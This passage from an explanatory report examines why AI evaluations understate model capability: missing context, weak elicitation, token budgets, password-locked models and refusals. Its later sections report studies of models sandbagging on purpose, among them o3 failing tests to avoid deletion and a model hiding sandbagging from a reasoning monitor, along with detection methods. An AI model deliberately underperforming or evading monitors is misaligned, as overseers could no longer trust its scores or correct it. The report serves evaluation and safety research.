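where M is the harm from a wrong response, C the cost of gathering more context, such as the user's impatience, and λ the weight the designer gives to that cost. Suppose a wrong refund costs the company $20 and a manager's reply costs $4 of working time. An agent with a 75% chance of guessing wrong faces an expected loss of $15 and should ask. If an old email makes it 95% sure of the rule, the expected loss is $1 and it should go ahead.

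### Background that doesn't cure the problem

Jo and colleagues are mainly concerned with users who don't yet know what they want. They name the problem after the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and it hauls water until the room floods. Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay may have only a vague idea of the argument, so by writing a full draft the chatbot makes decisions that the user has not yet thought about. Clarifying questions are usually meant to recover an aim the user already has, but this user may not have one yet.

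To test whether more context would solve this, they wrote eleven requests covering writing, advice, mathematics and coding. They gave each request, with and without background about the user, to two research systems: CollabLLM, built to be an active collaborator, and STaR-GATE, trained to ask clarifying questions.

In three of the requests for advice, CollabLLM asked questions when it had no background and gave advice immediately when it had some. One user kept putting off mathematics homework. Without background, CollabLLM asked what made the user lose focus. When the background said that the user was a clinically depressed PhD student with a full schedule, it offered reassurance and standard productivity techniques without finding out why the user kept stopping. In a request about matrices, CollabLLM failed to use information it already had. The background named two ideas the student didn't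 understand, but CollabLLM gave a full worked solution that addressed neither.

STaR-GATE had the opposite fault of asking for information it didn't need. When a beginner's program printed 9 instead of the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10, STaR-GATE asked which aspects of the code the user found most interesting.

These examples show that a model can answer prematurely even when it has background, but not how often this happens. Jo and colleagues chose the requests and judged the replies themselves, and they report no rates. The comparison also seems flawed, because in four of the eleven cases a reply labelled as written without background includes a detail found only in the background, such as the user's computer science degree. CollabLLM's replies in the three advice cases don't have this problem. Even in those cases, someone who has supplied more background arguably needs fewer questions,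 and many beginners would rather have their code fixed than discuss it.

### Patients who leave things out

Medicine is a good place to study these steps because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and doctors learn to ask about them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had doctors write ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Each of 1,298 UK adults received one or two scenarios and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

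When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, the three models mentioned one in 65.7%, 67.0% and 73.2% of cases. Participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, a lower rate than the control group's.

So about 26 points were lost before a model had named a relevant condition, and at least 34 more afterwards. Only the first loss can be due to information the model lacked. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. In the other 9, the participant never gave the missing details.

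Missing details don't explain all of the first loss. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second loss occurred in communication from the models to the participants. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, but only 34% of these were right, and the conditions participants chose were not much more likely to be right. Having another group of participants read only the models' answers to the full scenarios would show how much of the total loss came from incomplete descriptions.

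Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard. Tests with simulated users, such as Pu and colleagues', may therefore overstate how well asking people for missing information works.

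In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*, and it also described the system in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO runs several AI agents as a panel that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. Both the system and the physicians in the comparison started with only part of each case and had to request further findings step by step. Park Jeong-min reports in the Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches and 22% for physicians without them. On emergency cases it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

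The physicians were generalists working alone. Dmytro Syzov, reporting for InternetUA (2026), notes that specialists or teams would normally handle such hard cases, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with a further gain from the panel. An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), put the panel's average gain at 11 points across models from several companies. The panel also improved the choice of tests. OpenAI's o3 alone got 78.6% of cases right with tests costing an estimated $7,850 per case, while MAI-DxO got 79.9% right for $2,397. How well a model gathers information therefore depends partly on the scaffold around it.

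The Microsoft result does not contradict Bean and colleagues'. MAI-DxO's task was to ask questions, so the test measured whether it could identify useful ones and use the replies, not whether it would notice that information was missing and ask unprompted. The chatbots in the British study were not assigned to ask questions, and they depended on members of the public to describe symptoms and act on the advice. They were also models from 2024, while MAI-DxO did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the instructions alone. The Microsoft test was a simulation, so it did not establish patient outcomes, as EconoTimes notes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

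*MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with 8 experts and 14 trainees in psychiatric interviews with simulated patients. The experts scored higher than the best model on professional interviewing, which includes efficient, purposeful questioning (4.25 to 3.72). But the best models scored higher than the experts on the appropriateness of treatment (3.48 to 2.96). The expert group was small, but the results suggest that a model can be relatively good at deciding what to do with information and worse at collecting it.

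### Missing information or missing ability?

The argument for classifying a failure to ask as missing information is that the model succeeds when given the fact. If the billing agent repairs the refund correctly whenever it has the policy, it can do the repair, so a low score on a test without the policy would understate its programming skill.

Failing to ask can be seen as a missing capability, because many jobs require asking questions. A doctor who prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies can't blame the patient for not mentioning one. The QuestBench planning results support this view, because choosing the question was a hard reasoning task that models often failed even when they could solve the completed problem. But if a model has recognised the gap and a short instruction is enough to make it ask, the failure comes from its disposition.

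The best-possible-score formula makes the disagreement more precise. A*(X) assumed that the reader had only the information X. Let A*_ask be the best accuracy that any strategy could reach if it could also put questions to whoever is available. The error then splits into

1 − A = [1 − A*_ask] + [A*_ask − A].

The agent in the earlier example scored 20% with no hint of the refund rule. If nobody can answer its questions, A*_ask is still 25%, and missing information still explains 75 of the 80 points of error. If a manager would tell it the rule, A*_ask is 100%, and missing information explains none of the error, even though the agent behaved identically. All 80 points then come from the agent's failure to ask, its failure to use the reply, or some other fault such as a low step limit.

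Testers should establish who will supply information in real use before they classify the failure. If the company's software attaches the refund policy to every billing task, the agent will never need to ask for it, so a test that leaves it out doesn't measure how the agent will perform in use. If customers will describe their own problems, many will leave out details, and the agent must be able to ask for them. A medical chatbot for the public also needs this ability, more than one that receives a complete record from a nurse. An expert who wants to misuse a model may supply every necessary detail without being asked, so a model that fails only because it doesn't ask may still be dangerous in that person's hands.

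When testers don't know who will use the model, they can run the same tasks twice, once with the information supplied and once with it available only on request, and report both scores. If the billing agent scores 80% with the policy in its instructions and 30% when it has to ask a manager for it, the company can expect to gain about 50 points by attaching the policy to each task.

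## When the test fails to bring out what the model can do

Attaching the refund policy to every task gives the billing agent the information it needs, but the agent still has only 20 steps. Suppose it passes 50% of the tasks with 20 steps and 90% with 60. The extra steps gave it time to finish reading the code and test its fix, but no new information about refunds. Elicitation is everything testers do to bring out what a model can do, including prompting, tools, computing time and training. If they do too little of it, the score understates the model's ability.

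### The elicitation gap

Better elicitation changes how a model works on a task without adding to what it knows about the task. Allowing the agent forty more steps, for example, brings its accuracy closer to A*, the best accuracy anyone could reach from the material supplied, but doesn't change A* itself. Supplying the policy raises A* because it adds information.

Let A_E be the model's highest accuracy under any of a set E of elicitation methods that add no information. The error then splits into three parts:

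1 − A = [1 − A*(X)] + [A*(X) − A_E] + [A_E − A].

The last part, A_E − A, is the elicitation gap. In the billing example A* is 100%, A_E is 90% and A is 50%, so 40 of the 50 points of error come from poor elicitation. The other 10 may reflect a missing ability, but an elicitation method outside E might have removed them, so the measured gap is only a minimum estimate of the true gap.

A worked example in the prompt can both supply missing information and show the agent how to work. Suppose testers show the agent a finished fix for another customer, including the amount refunded. An agent without the policy can work out the fee from it, so A* rises. An agent with the policy learns no new fact about refunds, but it sees what a complete fix looks like. To separate the two effects, testers can use an example from an unrelated task, such as a repaired calendar. Any gain then comes from showing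 the agent how to work. This effect may often be the larger one. According to Shigemura's *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), Min and colleagues found in 2022 that the format of worked examples often matters more than their content.

A prompt can supply the ability that the test is meant to measure. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model has a capability only if some reasonable prompt brings it out. In a test of translating single French words, a prompt can reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't reasonably include a French–English dictionary.

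### Prompts, tools and longer reasoning

Testers measure a prompt's effect by running the same tasks with different wording. Shigemura's small study shows how much the request can matter. Three models, GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced 300 stories and pieces of advice, none of which had a supernatural or unexplained event solve the problem. When Shigemura asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80% to 87% of 90 trials.

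Shigemura acknowledges that one person labelled all the outputs, that the web versions of the models could change, and that the direct requests were an exploratory addition. Ambiguous stories also counted as having an ordinary solution, which pushed the count of miraculous solutions towards zero. No story prompt asked for a miracle, so the models did not fail by leaving miracles out. Listing miracles is also easier than building a story around one. The study does show that a model's ordinary output is a poor measure of its knowledge.

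Testers can measure a tool's effect the same way, by running the tasks with and without it. A Python interpreter lets the billing agent check its fix but gives it no information about refunds. Internet access is harder to classify, because the agent might use it to find the refund policy.

*LLM Complexity* (2026) describes a way to compare shorter and longer reasoning while keeping luck out of the comparison. It has the model write one chain of reasoning of up to 16,000 tokens, cuts the chain off at set lengths, and asks for an answer from each shortened version. Because all the answers come from the same chain, a difference between them reflects the extra reasoning. However, the method could understate what short reasoning can do, because a model told in advance that it had only 1,000 tokens might have used them better.

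The effect of a reasoning setting also varies between models. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models on 161 agent tasks at low, medium and high settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose by 23.6 points from low to high, to about 56%, and nearly all of the gain came between medium and high. GPT-5.4 stayed between 57.8% and 61.5%, so its lead was large at the low setting but small at the high one.

### The AISI protocol

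The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a checklist for experiments like this. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the checklist and notes that elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times the computing power. For the billing agent, the steps would be as follows.

1. Set a baseline, such as the agent's score with the standard prompt and 20 steps.
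2. Choose the analysis, for example a comparison of pass rates with and without a new scaffold.
3. Run a small pilot to find out whether the experiment works.
4. Keep the tasks used for improving the setup apart from those used for the final score.
5. Improve the setup. Fix glaring failures, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning.
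6. Report the results in a standard format, including the methods that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, suggests using two to five tasks for first explorations, 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. With 100 billing tasks, testers might use 4, 72 and 24. They should not look at the last 24 until they have finished tuning.

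Breaking this rule can produce a large false gain. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on the same 24 tasks, and every prompt has a true pass rate of 50%. The best prompt will score about 69% by luck alone, then fall back to around 50% on new tasks. A final set of 24 tasks still has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. NAAIMES treats its percentages as a rule of thumb.

The network also advises testers to compare their early results with the developer's published scores. A company that hosts someone else's model may run it with reduced numerical precision or a shorter context, which makes the model perform worse in ways that changing the prompt can't fix.

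### How scores rise with larger budgets

Computing time is easy to vary, and researchers at AISI have measured its effect on a wide range of tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2025 and early 2026 far more tokens than most tests allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain over the usual token budget. Where published tests use different budgets, the comparison uses the upper end of their range.

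| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

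The gains differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. The small gain on TerminalBench also needs care, because the usual budget was already close to the largest one tested. To see whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope at the largest budget T:

g = [y(T) − y(T/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the score. This is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call anything below 1 point weak growth. By this measure all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, and so were all ten models on a separate set of hacking tasks. On HealthBench all six had levelled off within the usual budget.

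Part of the gain comes from repeated submissions, and not all of that part is elicitation. In half of the runs, the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, which is information about the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, although the model might not have known which one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most of the tests. Accepting any right answer is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but it would overstate the performance of a medical chatbot whose users can't check the answer.

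Tests with low token limits underestimate models most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. It measures ability by the 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models on AISI's hacking tasks, increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. No model with a limit below 30 million tokens finished a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

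Low limits can still be useful for comparing models. AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests because the models succeeded too often without it for AISI to calculate their time horizons. AISI accepts that the resulting scores understate what the models can do.

A larger token budget improves some poor results but not all of them. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents have to turn their own abilities into cheap programs that others can run at scale. When the researchers let runs continue past the budget, Claude Opus 5's score on one task rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But most agents fell short for other reasons, and some did poorly without running out of tokens. Managing a budget is also a skill, so an agent that wastes its tokens may lack an ability that matters in real work.

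### Settings that published studies leave out

Readers can't judge whether a low score reflects poor elicitation unless they know how the researchers ran the test. In an audit that first appeared in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 2.2% of abstracts on models with a reasoning mode disclose whether it was on. In the full texts they could check, 71.9% of papers described their prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools disclosed whether the models had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every setting that applied, though the share reached 3% for papers from 2026.

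The omissions matter because small losses multiply. If nine settings each preserved 90% of a model's performance, and their effects were independent, the test would show only 39% of it. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with a chain of nine downgrades that takes a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. The chain is only a rough sketch, because they had to estimate six of the steps and the model changed along with the setting in the other three. A language model extracted the settings from the papers, and full text was available for only about a quarter of the papers.

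### Did training reveal the ability or create it?

Fine-tuning is the most powerful way to elicit a capability, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Suppose the billing agent passes 10% of the tasks before training and 80% afterwards. The training may have brought out an ability already in the weights, or taught the agent a new one.

The usual argument that a model already had an ability is that it needed very few examples to show it. If one demonstration raises a model's score from 10% to 80% on a varied set of programming tasks, the model must already have had most of the knowledge it now uses, because a single solved problem can't contain it all.

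But one example can contain the only thing a model lacked. An agent that can program but doesn't know the refund rule might learn the $5 fee from one finished fix and then pass every task, because the training supplied the missing fact. A quick learner can also build a new skill out of old ones, as a strong chess player can after hearing the rules of a variant. The number of examples needed also depends on the training method. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a method that changes far fewer weights than full fine-tuning recovered more of one model's suppressed ability from four examples than full fine-tuning did from sixteen.

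Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, agree that accuracy and sample counts don't cleanly separate revealing from teaching. They propose to measure how much the training data put into the model, in bits. Let ℓᵢ be the model's penalty on example i just before training on it, using the same −log₂ penalty as the measure of usable information. Let L be the finished model's average penalty on new examples. For n training examples, the excess description length is

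EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

Suppose a model guesses evenly among four options, for a loss of 2 bits per question. If a single training example is enough for it to answer every later question with certainty, L is zero and EDL is 2 bits. If it keeps guessing for the first 100 examples and then masters the task, EDL is 200 bits. If the training answers are random, the model can't learn anything from them that applies to new cases, so EDL is near zero however many examples there are.

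A large improvement from only a few bits of information suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. But the model often learns only the answer format from the first examples, and the measure counts those bits too. We also can't tell from the number of bits where revealing an ability ends and teaching one begins. For someone who can retrain the model, that distinction matters less than how much training is needed, because they can easily get an ability that takes only a few examples, whether or not the model already had it.

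### Models with a known hidden ability

The argument from few examples would be easier to judge if researchers knew in advance what a model could do. Greenblatt and colleagues arranged this by training "password-locked" models, which answered as well as they could when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the hidden ability without the password, with the model's password-unlocked score as their target.

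On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on one good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter contains little information. Training on one kind of problem usually restored performance on other kinds too. Poor demonstrations worked less well. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, scores often stayed far below the target no matter how many were used.

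Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the locked model's programming ability. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics and so produced few correct solutions to reward.

These experiments show that a hidden ability usually comes back quickly. To infer that a quickly appearing ability was hidden, testers also need to know that a missing ability takes longer to appear. The study contains some evidence for this. Before using the weaker model, Pythia-1B, as the model to be imitated, the researchers trained it on strong answers to a tenth of the problems. In mathematics that was about 1,250 problems, and Pythia-1B was still very bad at them. The comparison is imperfect because such a small model may learn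 more slowly.

The locks were also fairly weak. In a small test, toy models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) introduced models whose hidden ability was harder to bring out. Prompting could still bring it out on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task.

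*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used newer and larger models, and training again brought out hidden abilities. But it cautions that password-locked models, which follow a simple rule about a password, may be easier to elicit than models that hold back because of their own goals or reasoning. Methods that work on password-locked models therefore may not work on a model that sandbags.

### Deciding when to stop

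Testers can't prove that they have elicited everything a model can do, however many prompts they try. A password-locked model, for example, hides an ability unless the prompt contains the password. If the password is eight letters long, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and all but one leave the model looking weak. Fine-tuning gets around the password, but it requires good demonstrations or a way to recognise good answers, and testers may have neither if the hidden ability exceeds their own.

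Adding computing time also gets expensive quickly. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points on its hacking tasks. If a doubling adds 3 points, a model that scores 50% needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as many tokens, to reach 80%. In another experiment, on simulated multi-step attacks, AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. This improved results by up to 59%, and they were still improving at that budget.

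Evaluators could therefore stop increasing the budget at the point where a model stops solving harder tasks. AISI is trying to define such "minimum informative budgets". A flat curve shows only that a larger budget no longer helps with the same setup. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on four of the five tests ended because the model had begun to repeat itself, well before it ran out of tokens. A different scaffold or some training might have helped it make further progress.

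Evaluators can also stop once they have tried as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the people they are worried about could. AISI considers what skills, knowledge and computing power different malicious actors would have. If the concern is a lone user with a subscription, extensive prompting may be enough, but a well-funded group that has stolen the weights could also fine-tune the model. Both kinds of actor will be able to do more as computing gets cheaper and techniques improve, so evaluators need a safety margin and a date for repeating the test.

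Before they rely on a negative result, evaluators can try their procedure on a password-locked model. If the procedure fails to recover an ability they know the model has, they have stopped too early. The billing company can stop much sooner than these evaluators because it only needs to know how well the agent works with the prompt, tools and step limit it will have on the job. It can keep improving those as long as the gain is worth the time and money.

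## Refusal, sandbagging and other reasons a model may hold back

Better prompts, tools and step limits help the billing agent if it is trying to fix the refund. But a model may have the information, ability and time to do a task and still do less than it could. It may refuse openly, or do a quick job and skip the checks. It may have its own idea of what a good answer contains and leave out something the grader wanted. It may also sandbag, which means strategically underperforming to deceive testers into underestimating what it can do. The other behaviors are not attempts to deceive testers about the model's abilities.

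### Refusal and low effort

An open refusal is easy to spot in a transcript, but a grader that counts only right answers will score it as a mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, gives an example from a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological threats. OpenAI treats a score of 80% on this test as a warning sign. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions or given deliberately limited answers. Counting all of these responses as correct raised the score to 90.00%.

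Astra got 38 questions right, and the adjustment counted its 16 refusals as correct. It needed 10 of those 16 to reach the 80% threshold. Astra was right on 86% of the 44 questions it answered, so it would probably have crossed the threshold if it had answered everything, unless the questions it refused were much harder. OpenAI uses the adjusted score as a cautious upper bound, which makes sense for dangerous knowledge because someone may find a way around the refusals. A test of how useful the model is to customers should count a refusal as a failure.

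Low effort is harder to recognise. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's findings from 886 sessions of internal use of its model Claude Mythos 5. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Presenting a guess as a fact misleads the user, but unlike sandbagging, it makes the model look more competent rather than less. If the billing agent submits an untested fix, the company can tell it to run the tests first and see whether the score rises. If the score doesn't rise, the agent may lack the ability, since knowing what to check is itself a skill.

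### A different standard of what a good answer is

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how models reply to people in a mental-health crisis. Clinicians wrote 718 conversations and listed criteria for each, such as directing the person to a suitable crisis service, which they weighted by importance. The best of 25 models met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model met 71.4%. A model that misses a criterion may be unable to write the reply the clinicians wanted, or it may consider a different reply better.

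To separate these explanations, Rein and colleagues paired each failed reply with one that met the criterion. They asked the model that wrote the failed reply which message was better to send, without telling it the criterion or which reply was its own. In a second condition, they told it the criterion and asked which reply met it. The study covered 22 models and 3,922 missed criteria.

Of the credit the models lost, 85.0% was on criteria where the model recognised the compliant reply when given the criterion but did not otherwise prefer it. Only 4.1% was on criteria where the model could not tell the two replies apart even when given the criterion. When a reply omitted a practical resource, 39.4% of the models' explanations explicitly argued that leaving it out was right, compared with 5.3% when a reply omitted compassion.

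The 85.0% is an upper bound on how much of the loss comes from differing standards, because the models may have disliked something else about the compliant reply. When Rein and colleagues replaced that reply with a compliant one from another model, the share of comparisons in which the model preferred the alternative to its own reply rose from 10.4% to 34.0%.

Recognising a good reply is also easier than writing one. When the researchers gave a model its own account of what had been lacking, the resulting reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. If the model could easily write such a reply and merely disagreed about whether to do so, it should have done better, unless its account was wrong. In many of these failures, the model may therefore both apply a different standard and have some difficulty meeting the clinicians' one. Rein and colleagues leave open whose standard is right, which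 is a clinical question.

### Sandbagging with and without instructions

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* credits van der Weij and colleagues with showing in 2024 that a prompt can make models underperform specifically on tests of dangerous capabilities. Later that year Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that some leading models underperformed without being told to. One example is the arithmetic test in which a high score would lead to the removal of the skill.

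A model that scores 40% because a tester asked for 40% is following an instruction and hides nothing from that tester. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to get particular scores on a general-knowledge test and compared the results with their normal scores. The models that were better at following instructions also underperformed more readily. Experiments like this show whether a model could sandbag, but testers have to give it a reason to do badly, without telling it to, to find out whether it would choose to.

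O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes such a test, which OpenAI and Apollo Research ran in 2025. OpenAI's o3 model had to answer chemistry questions and found a hidden note about deleting high-scoring models. It worked out all the right answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

A threat doesn't always have this effect. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) gave three older models arithmetic questions and a document saying they would lose the skill if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini did as well as they had without the document, and Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 98.2% to 93.8%. Chaudhary then had another model rewrite the document repeatedly to make it more effective, and the three models' scores fell to 26.5%, 4.0% and 8.3% respectively. A tester who tries only one wording of a threat can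 therefore miss a large effect.

It is less clear that these models were acting strategically. Chaudhary argues that they were, because replacing a model's written reasoning with its reasoning from a normal run restored the right answer in 99.3% of 2,419 cases. This shows that the answer depended on the written reasoning, but not why the model reasoned as it did. A model that took the document as a request to fail would produce the same result. The models also did not always carry out their plans. On a general-knowledge test, GPT-4o-mini often wrote that it would answer wrongly and then gave the right answer.

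### What system cards from 2026 report

Developers now check models for sandbagging before release. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists one case of apparent deliberate underperformance. The model had used leaked answers to train other models, which made them unfairly accurate, and then submitted a less accurate one "so as to appear less suspicious". It was being deceptive, but it was hiding its cheating rather than a real ability, because the higher score would have come from the leaked answers.

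OpenAI tested whether Astra could sandbag on request. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the instruction to underperform cut accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% for both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A second model monitored their written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also instructed the models to evade detection, this monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which also covers answers and actions, caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors on this test.

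OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A clean monitoring record would therefore be weak evidence that Astra had not sandbagged on its own. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but did not tell it to evade the monitor, Astra did not hide its sandbagging. So the results are strong evidence that Astra can hide sandbagging from a monitor, but only weak evidence that it is inclined to.

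### Evaluation awareness as a motive

To sandbag strategically, a model has to suspect that it is being tested. Models have become better at recognizing tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. O'Brien cites tests by AISI in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in the reasoning of 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Transformer notes that Astra's true rate of evaluation awareness may be higher, since it writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models.

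A model that knows it is being tested has a motive to fail only if it also believes that a high score would make it lose something it wants to keep. Knowing about the test is not enough by itself, as students usually try harder when they know they are sitting an exam.

Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, varied this belief directly. They prompted the model Kimi K2.6 to pursue a goal and hide it from its developers, then gave it ordinary data-analysis questions. The model never underperformed when it saw only the questions. When a note described them as a test of dangerous capabilities, in which high scores would count against the model, it underperformed on 43% of them. After they fine-tuned the model on invented documents that made the note credible, the rate rose to 96% with the note and remained zero without it.

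The model's reasoning suggests why. Before the fine-tuning, it suspected in about half of the runs that the note was fake, and it nearly always answered honestly in those runs. When it accepted the note as genuine, it underperformed about 95% of the time. Evaluation awareness can also hide a tendency to sandbag, because a model that recognizes a threat as fake has no reason to underperform, and testers may wrongly conclude that it would ignore a real threat too. However, Kimi's goal came from the prompt, so the experiment shows how a model with that goal acts on this belief, not how many models have such a goal.

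### The below-chance test

One method clinical psychologists use to detect people who fake an impairment needs only the answers to a multiple-choice test. Someone who knows nothing will score close to chance, so someone who scores far below chance must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

With 100 four-option questions, the probability of getting exactly k right by guessing is

P(X = k) = C(100, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(100−k),

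where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 100. The average is 25 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. A guesser scores 20 or fewer about 15% of the time, 14 or fewer about 0.5% of the time, and 10 or fewer about once in 7,300 tests. A tester who accepts a false alarm rate of 1% would therefore flag a score of 14 or below.

The test catches only a model that avoids enough right answers to score well below chance. A model that knows the answers to a share s of the questions, avoids all of them and guesses the rest will average 25(1 − s) right answers. This average falls to 14 only if the model knows at least 44% of the answers. A model that knows 90 of the answers can look ignorant by guessing on every question, which gives it about 25, or look mediocre by scoring 60, and the test would miss it either way. So a score far below chance is strong evidence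 that the test-taker is avoiding right answers, but an ordinary score is hardly any evidence of honesty. Few human fakers score below chance either, which is why clinicians combine several tests.

The formula also assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge has a 25% chance of answering each question correctly. A model that always picks option A will score 10 if A is right only ten times. Testers can prevent this by shuffling the options.

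Two studies from April 2026 applied the test to small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, gave three models 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so chance was 10%. None of the models scored significantly below chance in any subject when told to underperform, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of them, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi 3.5 mini, mostly ignored the instruction. When Cacioli asked for the least likely answer instead, their scores mostly fell below 10%, once to 2.4%, which shows that they were able to avoid right answers.

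The third model, Llama 3 8B, followed the instruction by favouring certain positions in the list. It chose the fifth option, E, 31.8% of the time and the sixth, F, 26.1%. Its score fell, but not below chance, because the right answer was sometimes E or F.

Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, then rotated the options to test whether Llama favoured the position or the answers placed there. Llama still chose E about half the time. It was right on 72.1% of questions when the correct answer was at E, nearly double its honest score of 38.0%, and on 4.3% when it was at A. A model that ignored the content completely would have been right on only about 50% of the questions with the answer at E, so Llama was probably still using some of its knowledge.

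Testers could look for a sudden preference for certain answer positions as a sign of sandbagging. The evidence so far comes from one small model given an explicit instruction, and Cacioli cautions that nobody knows how often other kinds of pressure would produce the same pattern. A more capable model could avoid the pattern by picking plausible wrong answers in every position.

### An auditing game

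*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested detection methods under more realistic conditions. Researchers from AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which of them were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were benign but odd. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model that the red team had padded to look like a larger one. For comparison, the blue team also had a weak model that it knew to be honest.

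In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try out prompts and examine the models' internal states. In the second phase, it had another 80 and could also train the models. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
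| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

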